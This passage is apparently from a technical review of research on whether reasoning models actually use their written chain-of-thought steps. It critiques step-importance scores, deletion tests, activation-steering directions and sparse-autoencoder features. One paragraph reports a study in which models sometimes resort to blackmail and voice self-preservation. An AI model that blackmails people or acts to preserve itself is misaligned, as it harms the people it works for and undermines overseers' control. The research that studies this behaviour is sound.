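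A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The model can't reach the answer without the values of the parts, but it would have worked them out anyway, so writing one of them down does not make success more likely. Du and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how much a step changes what the model was already going to do. This choice makes advantage a poor measure of whether the model relies on the step.

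They also criticize the measure in *Thought Anchors*, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards the answer or away from it, and it can rise when probability shifts among irrelevant answers. When a model nearly always writes the same sentence, few replacements with a different meaning are left to compare it with. They found that, with thinking mode on, calculations were among the steps that most often mattered in Qwen3-1.7B's correct solutions, whereas Bogdan and colleagues found them less important than plans. The studies used different models and problems, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason the results differ.

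A model can also restate a removed idea in other words. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the chain, and measured its effect only in chains where it never returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the model's decision. Plans were harder to remove and had more effect. All kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important before the researchers excluded chains in which the idea returned.

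The same work gives a reason to distrust results from edited text. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other chains usually changed the rate of blackmail very little. It changed much more with sentences that carried the same kind of message but that the model had produced at that point in its own reasoning, and some of these removed the behaviour entirely. The model would also rarely have written a number shifted by 2, so the True-Thinking Score may understate how much a model uses its steps. The effect may be weaker in mathematics, though, because a sum leaves less room for reinterpretation than a decision about blackmail.

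### Removing steps from a finished chain

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use a test that takes fewer runs than resampling and needs no access to a model's probabilities. They delete one sentence from a finished chain and check whether the answer changes. They also give the model each sentence on its own and check whether it recovers the answer. Their score is N × (1 − S), where N is the share of deletions that change the answer and S is the share of single sentences that are enough to recover it. A step that is sufficient for the answer, such as an independent check that confirms it, would lower this score but raise the True-Thinking Score.

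They distinguish decoration, where writing out the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, from scaffolding, where it does but no single sentence seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an example of scaffolding. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 4% of the time. The individual sentences may well be redundant here. Deletion also leaves the later sentences in place, and Li and colleagues point out that these may still carry the deleted information. For example, if a chain adds 5 and 6 and then mentions "the 11 balls", the model can still read the 11 after the sum is deleted.

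Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest figures. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, 0.1% of deletions changed its answer, so they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to explain the result. If either route is sufficient on its own, deleting a step from one leaves the other, and the answer never changes.

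Their highest figures are also doubtful. On the same reviews, deleting one sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time, and single sentences recovered it in under 2% of cases. With only two possible labels, a model guessing without any relevant information would still repeat its original answer about half the time, so many of these replies probably contained neither label. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their steps, although DeepSeek-R1-32B's 91% on GSM8K also supports it. That 91% is far higher than the small shares of high-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. The two tests used different problems, edits and outcomes, and finding out which difference matters would require running both on the same chains.

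Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, prefer to cut a chain short instead of altering it, since the effect of an alteration depends on how the model interprets the altered text. They did run one test with altered numbers, using gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems. When they changed half the numbers in the text written after the answer had settled, the model kept its answer in 72% of runs. When they cut the chain at that point and changed half the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 27%. They conclude that the later steps have little to no influence. But the earlier steps were intact when the later text was altered, so the test could only show whether the later steps were necessary, not whether they could serve as a backup if the earlier ones were damaged. And if wrong numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, the model was still using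 that text.

Instead of editing the text, Li and colleagues briefly retrain the model so that it is unlikely to write a given step, while keeping its predictions on other reasoning close to the original. They then stop both versions of the model just before the step and compare their confidence in the answer that the original model gives there. Retraining against high-scoring steps changed answers far more often than retraining against low-scoring ones. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Their measure tests whether the computation that produces a step also supports the answer, whether or not the step is written. A sentence could therefore score high on this measure and near zero on the True-Thinking Score if the model had done the step's computation in its activations before writing the sentence.

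## Making a model use or ignore a written step

A True-Thinking Score measures how much a step influences the answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried to change that influence without changing the step's wording. They compared the activations of steps that had very high scores with those of steps that scored zero, and steered the model with the difference, which they call the TrueThinking direction.

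### How the experiment works

For each layer, they took the residual stream at the last token of each step and computed

v = mean of h over steps scoring at least 0.9 − mean of h over steps scoring 0

The steps came from problems in the AMC, the American school competitions that lead up to AIME. Each model has its own vectors, one per layer. To steer, the experimenters pick a layer and add v to, or subtract it from, the activations at every token of one target step. The model must then answer immediately, as it does when they score a step. The text is the same with and without steering, so a different answer can only come from the changed activations.

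In an invented example, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 20. A model has written that the boxes hold 96 pencils, and its next step is "96 − 20 = 76". The experimenters change this step to "98 − 19 = 75".

The engagement test uses cases where the model gives the right answer, 76, whether it stops before the step or after the altered version, which contains an error. The experimenters add the vector to the altered step and count a flip if the model now answers wrongly.

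The disengagement test uses cases where the model would answer correctly before the step, but the altered step misleads it. The experimenters subtract the vector from the altered step and count a flip if the model goes back to the correct answer, 76.

Zhao and colleagues compared the TrueThinking direction with a random vector of the same length, the DropStep direction, and attention scaling. The DropStep direction is also a difference in means, but the steps are grouped by how much deleting them changes the model's confidence in the correct answer. Attention scaling multiplies the model's attention to the step's tokens at one layer by 100 in the engagement test and by 0 in the disengagement test. The main results cover three models: Nemotron 1.5B and versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. For each method, the researchers reported the rate from the layer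 that flipped the most answers.

### Getting a model to follow an error

These are the percentages of right answers that turned wrong in the engagement test:

| | TrueThinking | Random | DropStep | Attention × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, Qwen | 55.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| AMC, Llama | 17.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.8 |
| AMC, Nemotron | 35.7 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| MATH, Qwen | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
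| MATH, Llama | 14.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| MATH, Nemotron | 59.5 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 21.7 |
| AIME, Qwen | 55.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| AIME, Llama | 38.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| AIME, Nemotron | 39.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

In Qwen, the direction flipped about half of the answers, while a random vector flipped almost none. The DropStep direction is a better control than the random vector because it comes from real steps by the same procedure. It never flipped more than 11% of answers, so not just any difference between two groups of steps produces the effect.

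The results for Llama are much weaker. On MATH, the TrueThinking direction flipped 14.0% of answers, compared with 11.0% for DropStep. On AMC, where the vectors came from, simple attention scaling flipped more answers than the TrueThinking direction. Nemotron is much smaller than Llama but responded more strongly in every row, so size does not explain the difference. Within the Qwen family, though, the engagement effect was weaker in a 1.5B model than in the 7B one.

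The main problem with this test is that Zhao and colleagues count any wrong answer as following the error. If steering changes the answer to the pencil problem to 75, the model has probably copied the result stated in the altered step. If the new answer is 79, the model has worked out the altered subtraction, 98 − 19, and ignored the stated result. Any other number, such as 40, suggests that steering damaged the calculation. Only 79 would clearly show the model thinking through the step, as the direction's name implies. Because the experimenters shift each number at random, many altered steps contradict themselves in this way, so the new answers could be used to tell these cases apart. The paper does not report how often the new answer was one that the error implied.

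Their CommonsenseQA test would be a good way to check this. In the question about magazines, the distorted explanation points to train stations, and "train station" is one of the five options, so it would be easy to see whether the steered model picks it or an unrelated option such as "mortuary". Again, the published result is only how often the answer flips.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) made a similar check without steering. It injected errors, let models continue writing, and compared the continuations that reached a wrong answer with those that silently reached the right one. On all three datasets, tokens found only in the altered text reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong. So injected errors tend to mislead models through their content. It is still unknown whether steered models go wrong for the same reason.

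### Getting a model to ignore an error

In the disengagement test, these percentages of wrong answers became right:

| | TrueThinking, subtracted | Random | DropStep | Attention × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, Qwen | 55.7 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| AMC, Llama | 35.3 | 20.6 | 32.4 | 20.5 |
| AMC, Nemotron | 54.5 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 27.2 |
| MATH, Qwen | 69.2 | 30.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| MATH, Llama | 54.2 | 47.9 | 52.1 | 35.4 |
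| MATH, Nemotron | 56.3 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| AIME, Qwen | 53.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| AIME, Llama | 47.1 | 29.4 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| AIME, Nemotron | 91.2 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 70.6 |

The direction did better than every baseline in every row, but random vectors also restored between a fifth and three quarters of the answers. The test selects cases where the model already had the right answer before it read the altered step, so anything that makes the step harder to read may send the model back to that answer. Random vectors could do this by adding noise to the step's tokens, without carrying any signal for using or ignoring the step.

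The margin over a random vector is therefore better evidence of the direction's effect than the rate itself. Nemotron has the highest rate, 91.2% on AIME, but this is only 14.7 points above the random vector's, while Qwen's 69.2% on MATH is 39 points above. Averaged over the three datasets, the direction beats a random vector by about 33 points in Qwen, 13 in Llama and 12 in Nemotron.

Some of these margins probably come from very few cases. Zhao and colleagues do not report the number of cases, but it can be guessed from the percentages. Nemotron's four AIME rates are all within a tenth of a point of 31, 26, 27 and 24 cases out of 34. If that total is right, the TrueThinking direction restored five more answers than the random vector. Llama's rates fit a total of 34 on AMC and 48 on MATH, so the TrueThinking direction's lead over DropStep would be a single case on each. The true totals could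 be multiples of these. Qwen's results look more reliable even with small numbers, since its AIME rates fit 15 restored answers out of 28, compared with 6 for the random vector. The engagement test seems to have had more cases, because all of its random and DropStep rates are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 cases.

Reporting only the best layer's result also inflates every method's score. If a vector really restored 65% of answers at each of 28 layers, and results were independent across layers, the best layer would typically show about 80% on 34 cases. The actual inflation would be smaller because every layer is tested on the same cases, and it raises the baselines too. It can't explain the engagement results in Qwen, where the best layer for a random vector flipped no more than 4%. The experimenters had set aside a tenth of their cases for validation and could have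 used those to choose the layer before looking at the test cases.

The published results also don't show what would happen if the vector's sign were reversed, because they only add the vector in the engagement cases and subtract it in the disengagement cases. Each test starts with cases that are either all correct or all incorrect, so any change in accuracy counts as a success.

### Where the effect appears

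In Qwen 7B, layers 15 to 22 gave the strongest effects on all three datasets. If the best layer were due to chance, the peak should have varied more between datasets. Plots for the 1.5B and 14B Qwen models show similar patterns, with the effect concentrated in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these layers may concentrate latent reasoning, but a vector could also work best there simply because of where it is added. A vector added too early may point along directions that don't yet have their later meaning, and one added too late has few layers left in which to affect the tokens after the step.

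The vectors computed on AMC worked about as well on the other mathematics problems. Qwen's engagement rates were 55.0% on AMC, 49.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME, and Llama's rate on AIME was more than twice its rate on AMC. The direction therefore doesn't depend on details of the AMC problems. These are all competition problems in a similar style, so the transfer to CommonsenseQA is better evidence that the direction is general. The AMC vectors still flipped answers in both tests there when the experimenters applied them to middle layers. The experimenters call the signal universal, but competition mathematics and one set of everyday questions are limited evidence for that claim.

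### Self-checks that a model ignores

The experiment on self-checks avoids one weakness of the engagement test, because only the right answer counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues took passages in which a model checks its work and every step scores below 0.005. They altered the numbers in the reasoning before the check and left the check intact. They kept only the cases where the model then gave a wrong answer although the check was correct, so accuracy without steering was zero. With the TrueThinking direction added to the tokens of the check, the model answered correctly in about 51% of these cases at the best layer, which was in the same range as in the other tests.

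The vector has the same sign here as in the engagement test but the opposite effect on accuracy. It makes right answers wrong when added to a step with an error, and wrong answers right when added to a correct check. The simplest explanation is that it increases the influence of whatever the step contains. General damage to the model could easily produce wrong answers, but it is unlikely to produce the exact solution to a competition problem half the time.

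The model might also reach the right answer because the question is still in the prompt, and a disturbance could make it rely more on the question and less on the altered reasoning. Adding a random vector to the same checks would show how often this happens, but Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison. The rate would probably be well below 51%, because noise on the check would damage the correct part of the text rather than the wrong part.

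The result also shows that a decorative check can contain usable information. The model had the correct numbers in its text and activations, and changing the activations was enough to make the answer reflect those numbers.

### What the direction may stand for

A step that scores at least 0.9 is unusual, because it needs an effect of at least 0.8 in both halves of the score. Altering the step must move the model from near certainty to near disbelief, whether or not the earlier reasoning is intact. Sentences that state the final result, or the last number needed for it, are the most likely to do this.

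The TrueThinking direction may therefore mark a sentence as containing the answer. Adding it to "98 − 19 = 75" would make the model treat 75 as the result, and adding it to a correct self-check would make the model report the number from that check. Subtracting it from a false result would make the model treat that result as an intermediate remark. This account fits all three experiments and doesn't require the model to do any extra thinking about the step.

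Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, guarded against this problem by removing sentences that were enough to produce the answer on their own, since including them would confuse stating an answer with reasoning towards it. They then searched the remaining steps for a small set that still led the model to the right answer. Depending on the model and dataset, this set made up 18% to 31% of the steps written up to the point where the model could reach the answer.

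They then trained a probe to tell these important steps from removable ones, using only activations from before the model had written any later steps. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time. When the probe received a step's activations without the preceding reasoning, its accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. So models seem to hold information about which steps matter that goes beyond recognizing a sentence that gives the answer away.

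This makes it more plausible that the model has a signal for using a step, but it doesn't show that the TrueThinking direction is that signal. The probe was a small neural network that read all layers at once, so the information may not lie along a single direction. Changing such a signal may also have little or no effect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe could tell correct from incorrect reasoning, but steering against its error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%.

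Zhao and colleagues found that the direction's effect depends on how the steps are selected. When they selected steps using only the necessity half of the score, the resulting direction flipped 10.0% of engagement cases and 41.6% of disengagement cases on MATH. With the full score, it flipped 38.0% and 62.5%. The full-score figures match none of the models in the main results, so they must come from a different model or run. The comparison still suggests that the useful steps are those that can lead the model to the answer even when the earlier text is wrong. Both a sentence that states the result and a genuine second solution can do this. Computing the direction again without sentences that contain the final answer would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

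### Does the direction work through attention?

Adding the direction increased attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average across layers, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. A vector can have this effect in a simple way. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query q, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from the earlier token's stream by a matrix W. Leaving aside normalization, adding v to that stream changes the score by

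δ = q · Wv / √d

where d is the number of entries in q. The change is the same for every steered token. If the head was giving the whole step a share p of its attention, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of exp(δ).

A factor of 3.7 would raise a share from 10% to 29%, which is close to the reported average increase. The reversed vector would then lower a 10% share to 2.9%, a fall of 71%, much more than Zhao and colleagues measured. But the reported increase and fall come from different cases, and averages of percentages are hard to compare. A head that goes from 0.1% to 1% contributes an increase of 900% to the average, while no head can contribute a fall of more than 100%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the vector works better in one direction than in the other.

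In a LessWrong post, Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that attention alone does not control whether a model uses a step, because scaling attention had little effect in the engagement test. On their project page, they suggest that whether a model engages with a step may be determined before its attention changes. Their comparison between scaling attention and adding a vector is too uneven to support this view. They scaled attention in one layer, whereas a vector added to the residual stream can affect attention in every later layer. Multiplying attention by 100 is also a far larger change than roughly tripling it, and may leave the head with almost no attention for other tokens.

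Steering a token changes both how strongly a head attends to it and what the head passes on from it, since both depend on the token's residual stream. To separate the two effects, researchers could record the attention weights from a steered run and impose them on an unsteered run at every layer after the steered one. If the answer flipped as often as it did with steering, the direction would work mainly by drawing attention to tokens. If it flipped less often, the changed content of those tokens would have to matter too.

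### Ignoring an error or correcting it

A model that answers correctly despite an error in its written reasoning may have noticed the error and corrected it without writing so, rather than ignored it as the engagement test assumes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of such silent correction in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They put an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, three models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6% of problems.

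Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were skipping the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again from the question. They hid the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and the models still got some answers right. The models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. When the 8B model's own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K, its final answer was right only about 11% of the time, based on the published shares. Silent correction may therefore be largely a response to text the model would not have written, such as the altered steps in the engagement test.

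Phan and colleagues also computed a "critique vector". They averaged activations over the tokens of the final answer, then subtracted the mean for ordinary correct runs from the mean for runs that recovered from an injected mistake. On GSM8K problems with injected mistakes, Qwen3-4B answered 77% correctly without steering. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just above 50%. This result is easier to interpret than the flip rates because the researchers tested both signs on the same problems and accuracy had room to move either way. However, it is less direct evidence about the use of existing text, because the model kept writing during steering.

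Subtracting the critique vector thus has much the same effect as adding the TrueThinking direction to an altered step, in that more errors reach the answer. The TrueThinking direction might therefore stop a model from correcting an error it had noticed, rather than make it use a step it had ignored. The self-check experiment is evidence against this, because there the steered text is correct and the error is in the earlier reasoning, so a vector that suppressed correction should leave the answer wrong. Both studies used the same 8B Llama model, so comparing the two vectors in it would be a simple way to measure how closely they are related.

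### A switch or a dial?

The flip rates can't show whether steering along the direction switches the model between using a step and ignoring it, or gradually increases the weight the model gives the step. Even a small change in confidence can flip an answer that was already close to flipping.

Zhao and colleagues recomputed Nemotron's direction several times, each time replacing the steps scoring at least 0.9 with steps from a different range of scores. The direction's effect in the engagement test grew roughly in line with the scores, and steps scoring below 0.03 gave a direction with hardly any effect. They take this as a sign that the model has an implicit boundary between steps it uses and steps it does not.

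Steady growth suggests a gradual change rather than a threshold. The lack of effect at the lowest scores may also be due to vector length. The average activation of steps scoring 0.02 is probably close to that of steps scoring 0, so subtracting one from the other gives a short vector, which has little effect whatever its direction. Giving all the vectors the same length would remove this explanation. A more direct test for a threshold would raise the steering strength in small increments on a fixed set of cases, and record the model's confidence in both the right answer and the one that the error implies.

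The evidence so far best supports the view that steering adjusts how much a step's content influences the answer, at least in the 7B Qwen model. Attention may well be part of how this works. The model could also be reasoning more about the step, but none of the experiments distinguishes this from reading a number that the step already states.

No one seems to have independently replicated the steering experiment. Thinking Machines repeated only the scoring, because its service does not give access to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues scored steps in much larger models but steered none with more than 14 billion parameters. They describe the steering result as an existence proof and say better directions may be possible.

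## Starting step-by-step reasoning with an internal feature

The TrueThinking direction acts on a step that a model has already written. He and colleagues instead raised features that make a model start reasoning under a direct prompt. The outputs grew longer as accuracy rose, so the gain could come from hidden computation or from the steps the models now wrote.

### Finding and raising a feature

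He and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems from the training part of GSM8K, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. They recorded the activity zₖ of each feature k at the first generated token and computed

Δₖ = mean of zₖ under the chain-of-thought prompt − mean of zₖ under the direct prompt

The features with the largest differences, positive or negative, became candidates. A feature can respond to a prompt without affecting what the model does, so the experimenters raised the candidates one at a time on training problems and kept those that consistently helped. This left one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model. They fixed the features, layer and strength before the final tests. The flip rates for the TrueThinking direction, by contrast, came from whichever layer did best on the test cases.

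To raise feature k, they changed its value aₖ before the autoencoder's function φ acts on it:

aₖ′ = aₖ + α × (mean of |aₖ|)

Steering adds to the value instead of multiplying it, so it works even when the feature is inactive. Suppose φ sets negative values to zero, the feature's average size is 0.2, its current value is −0.5 and α is 15. The new value is −0.5 + 15 × 0.2 = 2.5, so the feature's activity goes from 0 to 2.5. In the experiments, α ranged from 15 to 70, which may well push a feature beyond any level that a prompt produces.

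To keep the autoencoder's errors out of the model, the experimenters added to h only the difference ĥ′ − ĥ between the activations rebuilt with and without the change. For example, suppose h = (2, 1), and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (1.8, 1.1) without the change and (2.8, 1.1) with the feature raised. Replacing h with (2.8, 1.1) would also change the second entry, which is unrelated to the feature. Adding the difference, (1, 0), gives (3, 1). The experimenters made this change only at the first generation step and then let the model continue normally.

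### Accuracy and output length

These are the results on the GSM8K test problems, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Model | Features raised | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
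| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

In the 8B Llama model, steering achieved 89% of the improvement that chain-of-thought prompting did, with about a third of the output (83 tokens). He et al. present steering as a more efficient way to elicit reasoning. But 83 tokens are enough to write out the full solution to many of these problems. One asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, and the working is 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to analyze the information, deduce intermediate conclusions, finalize the answer and present it in a set format, all of which takes up tokens. A prompt that asked only for the calculations would be a fairer comparison, but He et al. do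 not report one. The smaller Gemma model wrote more and was less accurate when steered than when given the chain-of-thought prompt.

An end-of-text marker in the prompt may be another cause of Gemma's low starting scores. As printed in the appendix, Gemma's direct prompt ends with this marker, but its chain-of-thought prompt does not. Having the marker just before the answer may lower Gemma's scores in a way that has nothing to do with reasoning, so part of its gain could come from undoing that effect.

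The features came from arithmetic problems but also helped on logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Steering raised the 8B Llama model's accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6%, still well below the 77.2% it reached with a chain-of-thought prompt. It raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 86.4% to 95.6%, matching its chain-of-thought score with 36 tokens instead of 136. The 70B Llama model wrote more when steered, 40 tokens instead of 7, but its accuracy stayed at about 94%.

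As a control, He and colleagues raised randomly chosen features from the same layer of the 8B Llama model. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 26.1% and output length 29 tokens, close to the unsteered results, so raising just any feature does not produce the effect. The control does not ensure pushes of equal size, however, because the formula scales each push by the feature's average value, which may be lower for a random feature than for the selected one. The candidate features that failed the screening would provide a stricter test, since they also differ between the two kinds of prompt.

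The experimenters also tried a vector computed as the ordinary difference in means between the two kinds of prompt. It did worse than the autoencoder features in every model they tested and sometimes had no useful effect. They suggest that such a vector mixes the signal for reasoning with signals for formatting and wordiness.

### A reasoning mode or a trigger for writing

He et al. view reasoning as an internal mechanism that several things can trigger, including a step-by-step prompt and steering. If they are right, the feature may put the model into a mode where it does more computation in its activations, and the written steps may be partly a by-product. A simpler explanation is that the feature makes the model start writing steps, which then improve the answer as they do after a chain-of-thought prompt.

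Making the model answer immediately could distinguish between the two readings. Steering should then raise accuracy if the feature starts latent reasoning, but leave it unchanged if the feature only triggers writing. The published results include no such case, because steering lengthened the average output in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

Steering's effect on the first token favours the second reading. Under a direct prompt, the model usually begins with the answer itself, and some answers are only about three tokens long. Steering makes "Let" the most likely first word. A reply that starts with "Let" can't be just a number, and it naturally continues as "Let's" followed by a first step, or as "Let x be". An unsteered model might do just as well if given the same opening.

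That would be easy to test. The experimenters could start the unsteered model's answer with "Let", have it continue, and compare its accuracy with the steered model's 73.3%. If the two matched, the choice of first word would be enough to explain the feature's effect. There is some precedent, since Wang and Zhou showed in 2024 that changing how a model picks its tokens can bring out reasoning without a step-by-step prompt. But the steered activation could also affect later tokens directly through attention, so the experimenters would also need to run the reverse test, keeping the steered activation but making the model start with its original first word.

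He and colleagues also varied when they intervened. The single Llama feature lost most of its effect if they raised it after the first generation step, and accuracy soon fell back towards the unsteered level. This is consistent with the feature being a trigger, because by then the model has usually begun to write its answer. The feature could still be a reasoning mode, since a model that stops after three tokens has little chance to use one. When they raised the top ten features instead, the effect faded more gradually and the outputs were longer. They infer that one feature can start the reasoning, but that sustaining it and putting it into words depends on several.

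In another test, He and colleagues compared the feature's natural activity with accuracy. They recorded its highest activity in the first 20 steps of each output on 200 GSM8K problems. This peak averaged 0.10 under the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt. Among the chain-of-thought outputs, it was no higher for correct answers (0.10) than for wrong ones (0.12). The feature's activity therefore indicates whether a model is reasoning in steps but not how well it reasons, as they also conclude.

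These figures count against the claim that chain-of-thought prompting works by activating this feature. The correlation between the feature's activity and the kind of prompt was only 0.14. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the mean. A feature that reached about 1.8 in one output out of 18 and stayed at zero in the rest would produce these numbers. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the feature seems to have little or no activity in most of the outputs where the model does reason step by step. Raising the feature is enough to start written reasoning in this model, but ordinary prompting seems able to start it by other means.

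Other prompts, such as ones telling the model to think carefully or to explain how it got the answer, raised the feature's activation at least as much as the step-by-step prompt did, so the feature isn't tied to one wording. But all of these prompts encourage the model to write out its working, so they can't separate reasoning from writing. Testing whether such features respond to reasoning itself or to words that tend to accompany it requires different controls.

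All six models had already learned to reason in writing and to follow instructions. Qwen's direct prompt switches off its thinking mode, forbids intermediate steps and asks for a single sentence, yet the steered 0.6B model wrote 357 tokens on average. The features might work partly by weakening the instruction to answer directly, in which case the model would go back to reasoning in writing, as it normally does with a mathematics problem.

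The study's title has moved towards the simpler reading. The January 2026 version called the phenomenon "A Latent Computational Mode", and the later one is called "Triggering Chain-of-Thought". The earlier version concluded that a step-by-step prompt is one way among others to set off an internal reasoning mechanism, but noted that the features might not be isolated reasoning mechanisms. The later version puts more weight on the comparison with a difference in means and on an experiment that suppresses the features. The conclusions have changed less, and the later version still describes the features as causally linked to the reasoning computation itself.

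### Suppressing the features

If the features matter for reasoning, suppressing them should hurt the performance of a model that has been asked to reason. To test this, He and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a chain-of-thought prompt and suppressed the 25 top-ranked features at every forward pass. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the outputs did not get shorter.

This is the best evidence that the features do more than start the writing, because the model still wrote at length but no longer reached the right answer. However, suppression affected 25 features throughout the output, whereas steering raised five features at one step, so the test is not the reverse of the steering experiment. A model could depend on some of those 25 features for arithmetic or for coherent text. The test also did not include the single features that worked in Llama.

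He and colleagues don't report a control run that suppresses 25 random features of similar activity. They report random features only for steering, and only in the 8B Llama model. Without that control, a general disturbance to the model remains a plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop also supports this explanation, because accuracy fell to about a third of the 34.5% the model scored under a direct prompt. If suppression had only taken the model out of its reasoning mode, accuracy should have stayed close to 34.5%.

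He and colleagues also made an error in describing the autoencoder they trained themselves for Qwen3-4B. They say it has 26,624 features, but three of the five features they steered are numbered above 58,000. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but anyone wanting to repeat the suppression test would have to resolve it first.

### What happened on GPQA

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, so guessing gives 25%. Steering hardly helped there, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in every model:

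| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Tokens with chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 28.2% | 20.7% | 423 ± 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.9% | 44.9% | 19.7% | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7% | 24.7% | 15.6% | 508 ± 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8% | 27.7% | 18.8% | 510 ± 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.8% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 291 ± 219 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.3% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 404 ± 133 |

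He and colleagues explain that such questions do not depend strongly on multi-step reasoning, so the features have little reasoning to trigger. A more likely explanation is that many outputs stopped at a length limit before they reached an answer. The study does not state a limit for these runs, so this is an inference from the output lengths. Qwen's outputs averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, while texts that end naturally vary more in length. If the limit was 512, a common setting, the average output was two tokens below it.

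The accuracies fit this explanation too. Five of the six models scored below chance, which is what happens when a missing answer counts as wrong. One of them, a 70B model, gets 41.9% of the questions right without any reasoning, so its below-chance score is hard to explain otherwise. The three models with the longest outputs lost 11 to 22 points, and the other three lost 5 to 8. He and colleagues also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its reasoning text. This model wrote about 3,600 tokens per question and did gain from a chain-of-thought prompt, so reasoning can help on GPQA when a model has room to finish.

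The same limit may have affected Qwen on GSM8K. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, the 4B model scored only 1.4 points higher than the 0.6B model, and their outputs averaged 421 and 400 tokens. If many of these outputs were cut off, chain-of-thought prompting would look worse than it is, and steering could match its score more easily. The suppression test used the same 61.1% as its baseline. A disturbed model that rambles until it reaches a limit would also have low accuracy and outputs that are no shorter. The limit can't have been the same everywhere, because Qwen's outputs on the logic puzzles averaged up to 559 tokens.

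On GPQA, models sometimes still answered immediately when He and colleagues raised the features strongly, which counts against a general reasoning mode. The larger Gemma model wrote only 18 tokens on average. A length limit can't explain such short answers, so whether the features start any reasoning seems to depend on the question.

### Earlier vectors that elicit reasoning

A steering vector computed as an ordinary difference in means had already seemed to work in a similar model. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) used about 300 questions and two instructions, one to think step by step and one to answer immediately. They averaged the activations over all token positions. Adding the vector once, while Llama 3 8B read the prompt, gave 79.15% on GSM8K, compared with 73.90% for chain-of-thought prompting. In Mistral 7B the scores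 were almost equal, at 51.40% with the vector and 50.72% with prompting.

We can't tell from these results how much reasoning the vector elicited, because Zhang and Viteri report no accuracy for the same models with neither steering nor a step-by-step prompt. In one of their examples, unsteered Mistral already works in steps. It counts the players and coaches for the girls' and boys' teams at four schools, but answers 24 because it doesn't add the two teams together. The steered model adds them and gets the correct 48. Here the vector improved a chain of thought rather than starting one. The 24.5% from He and colleagues is a much clearer starting point, because their prompt forbids explanations.

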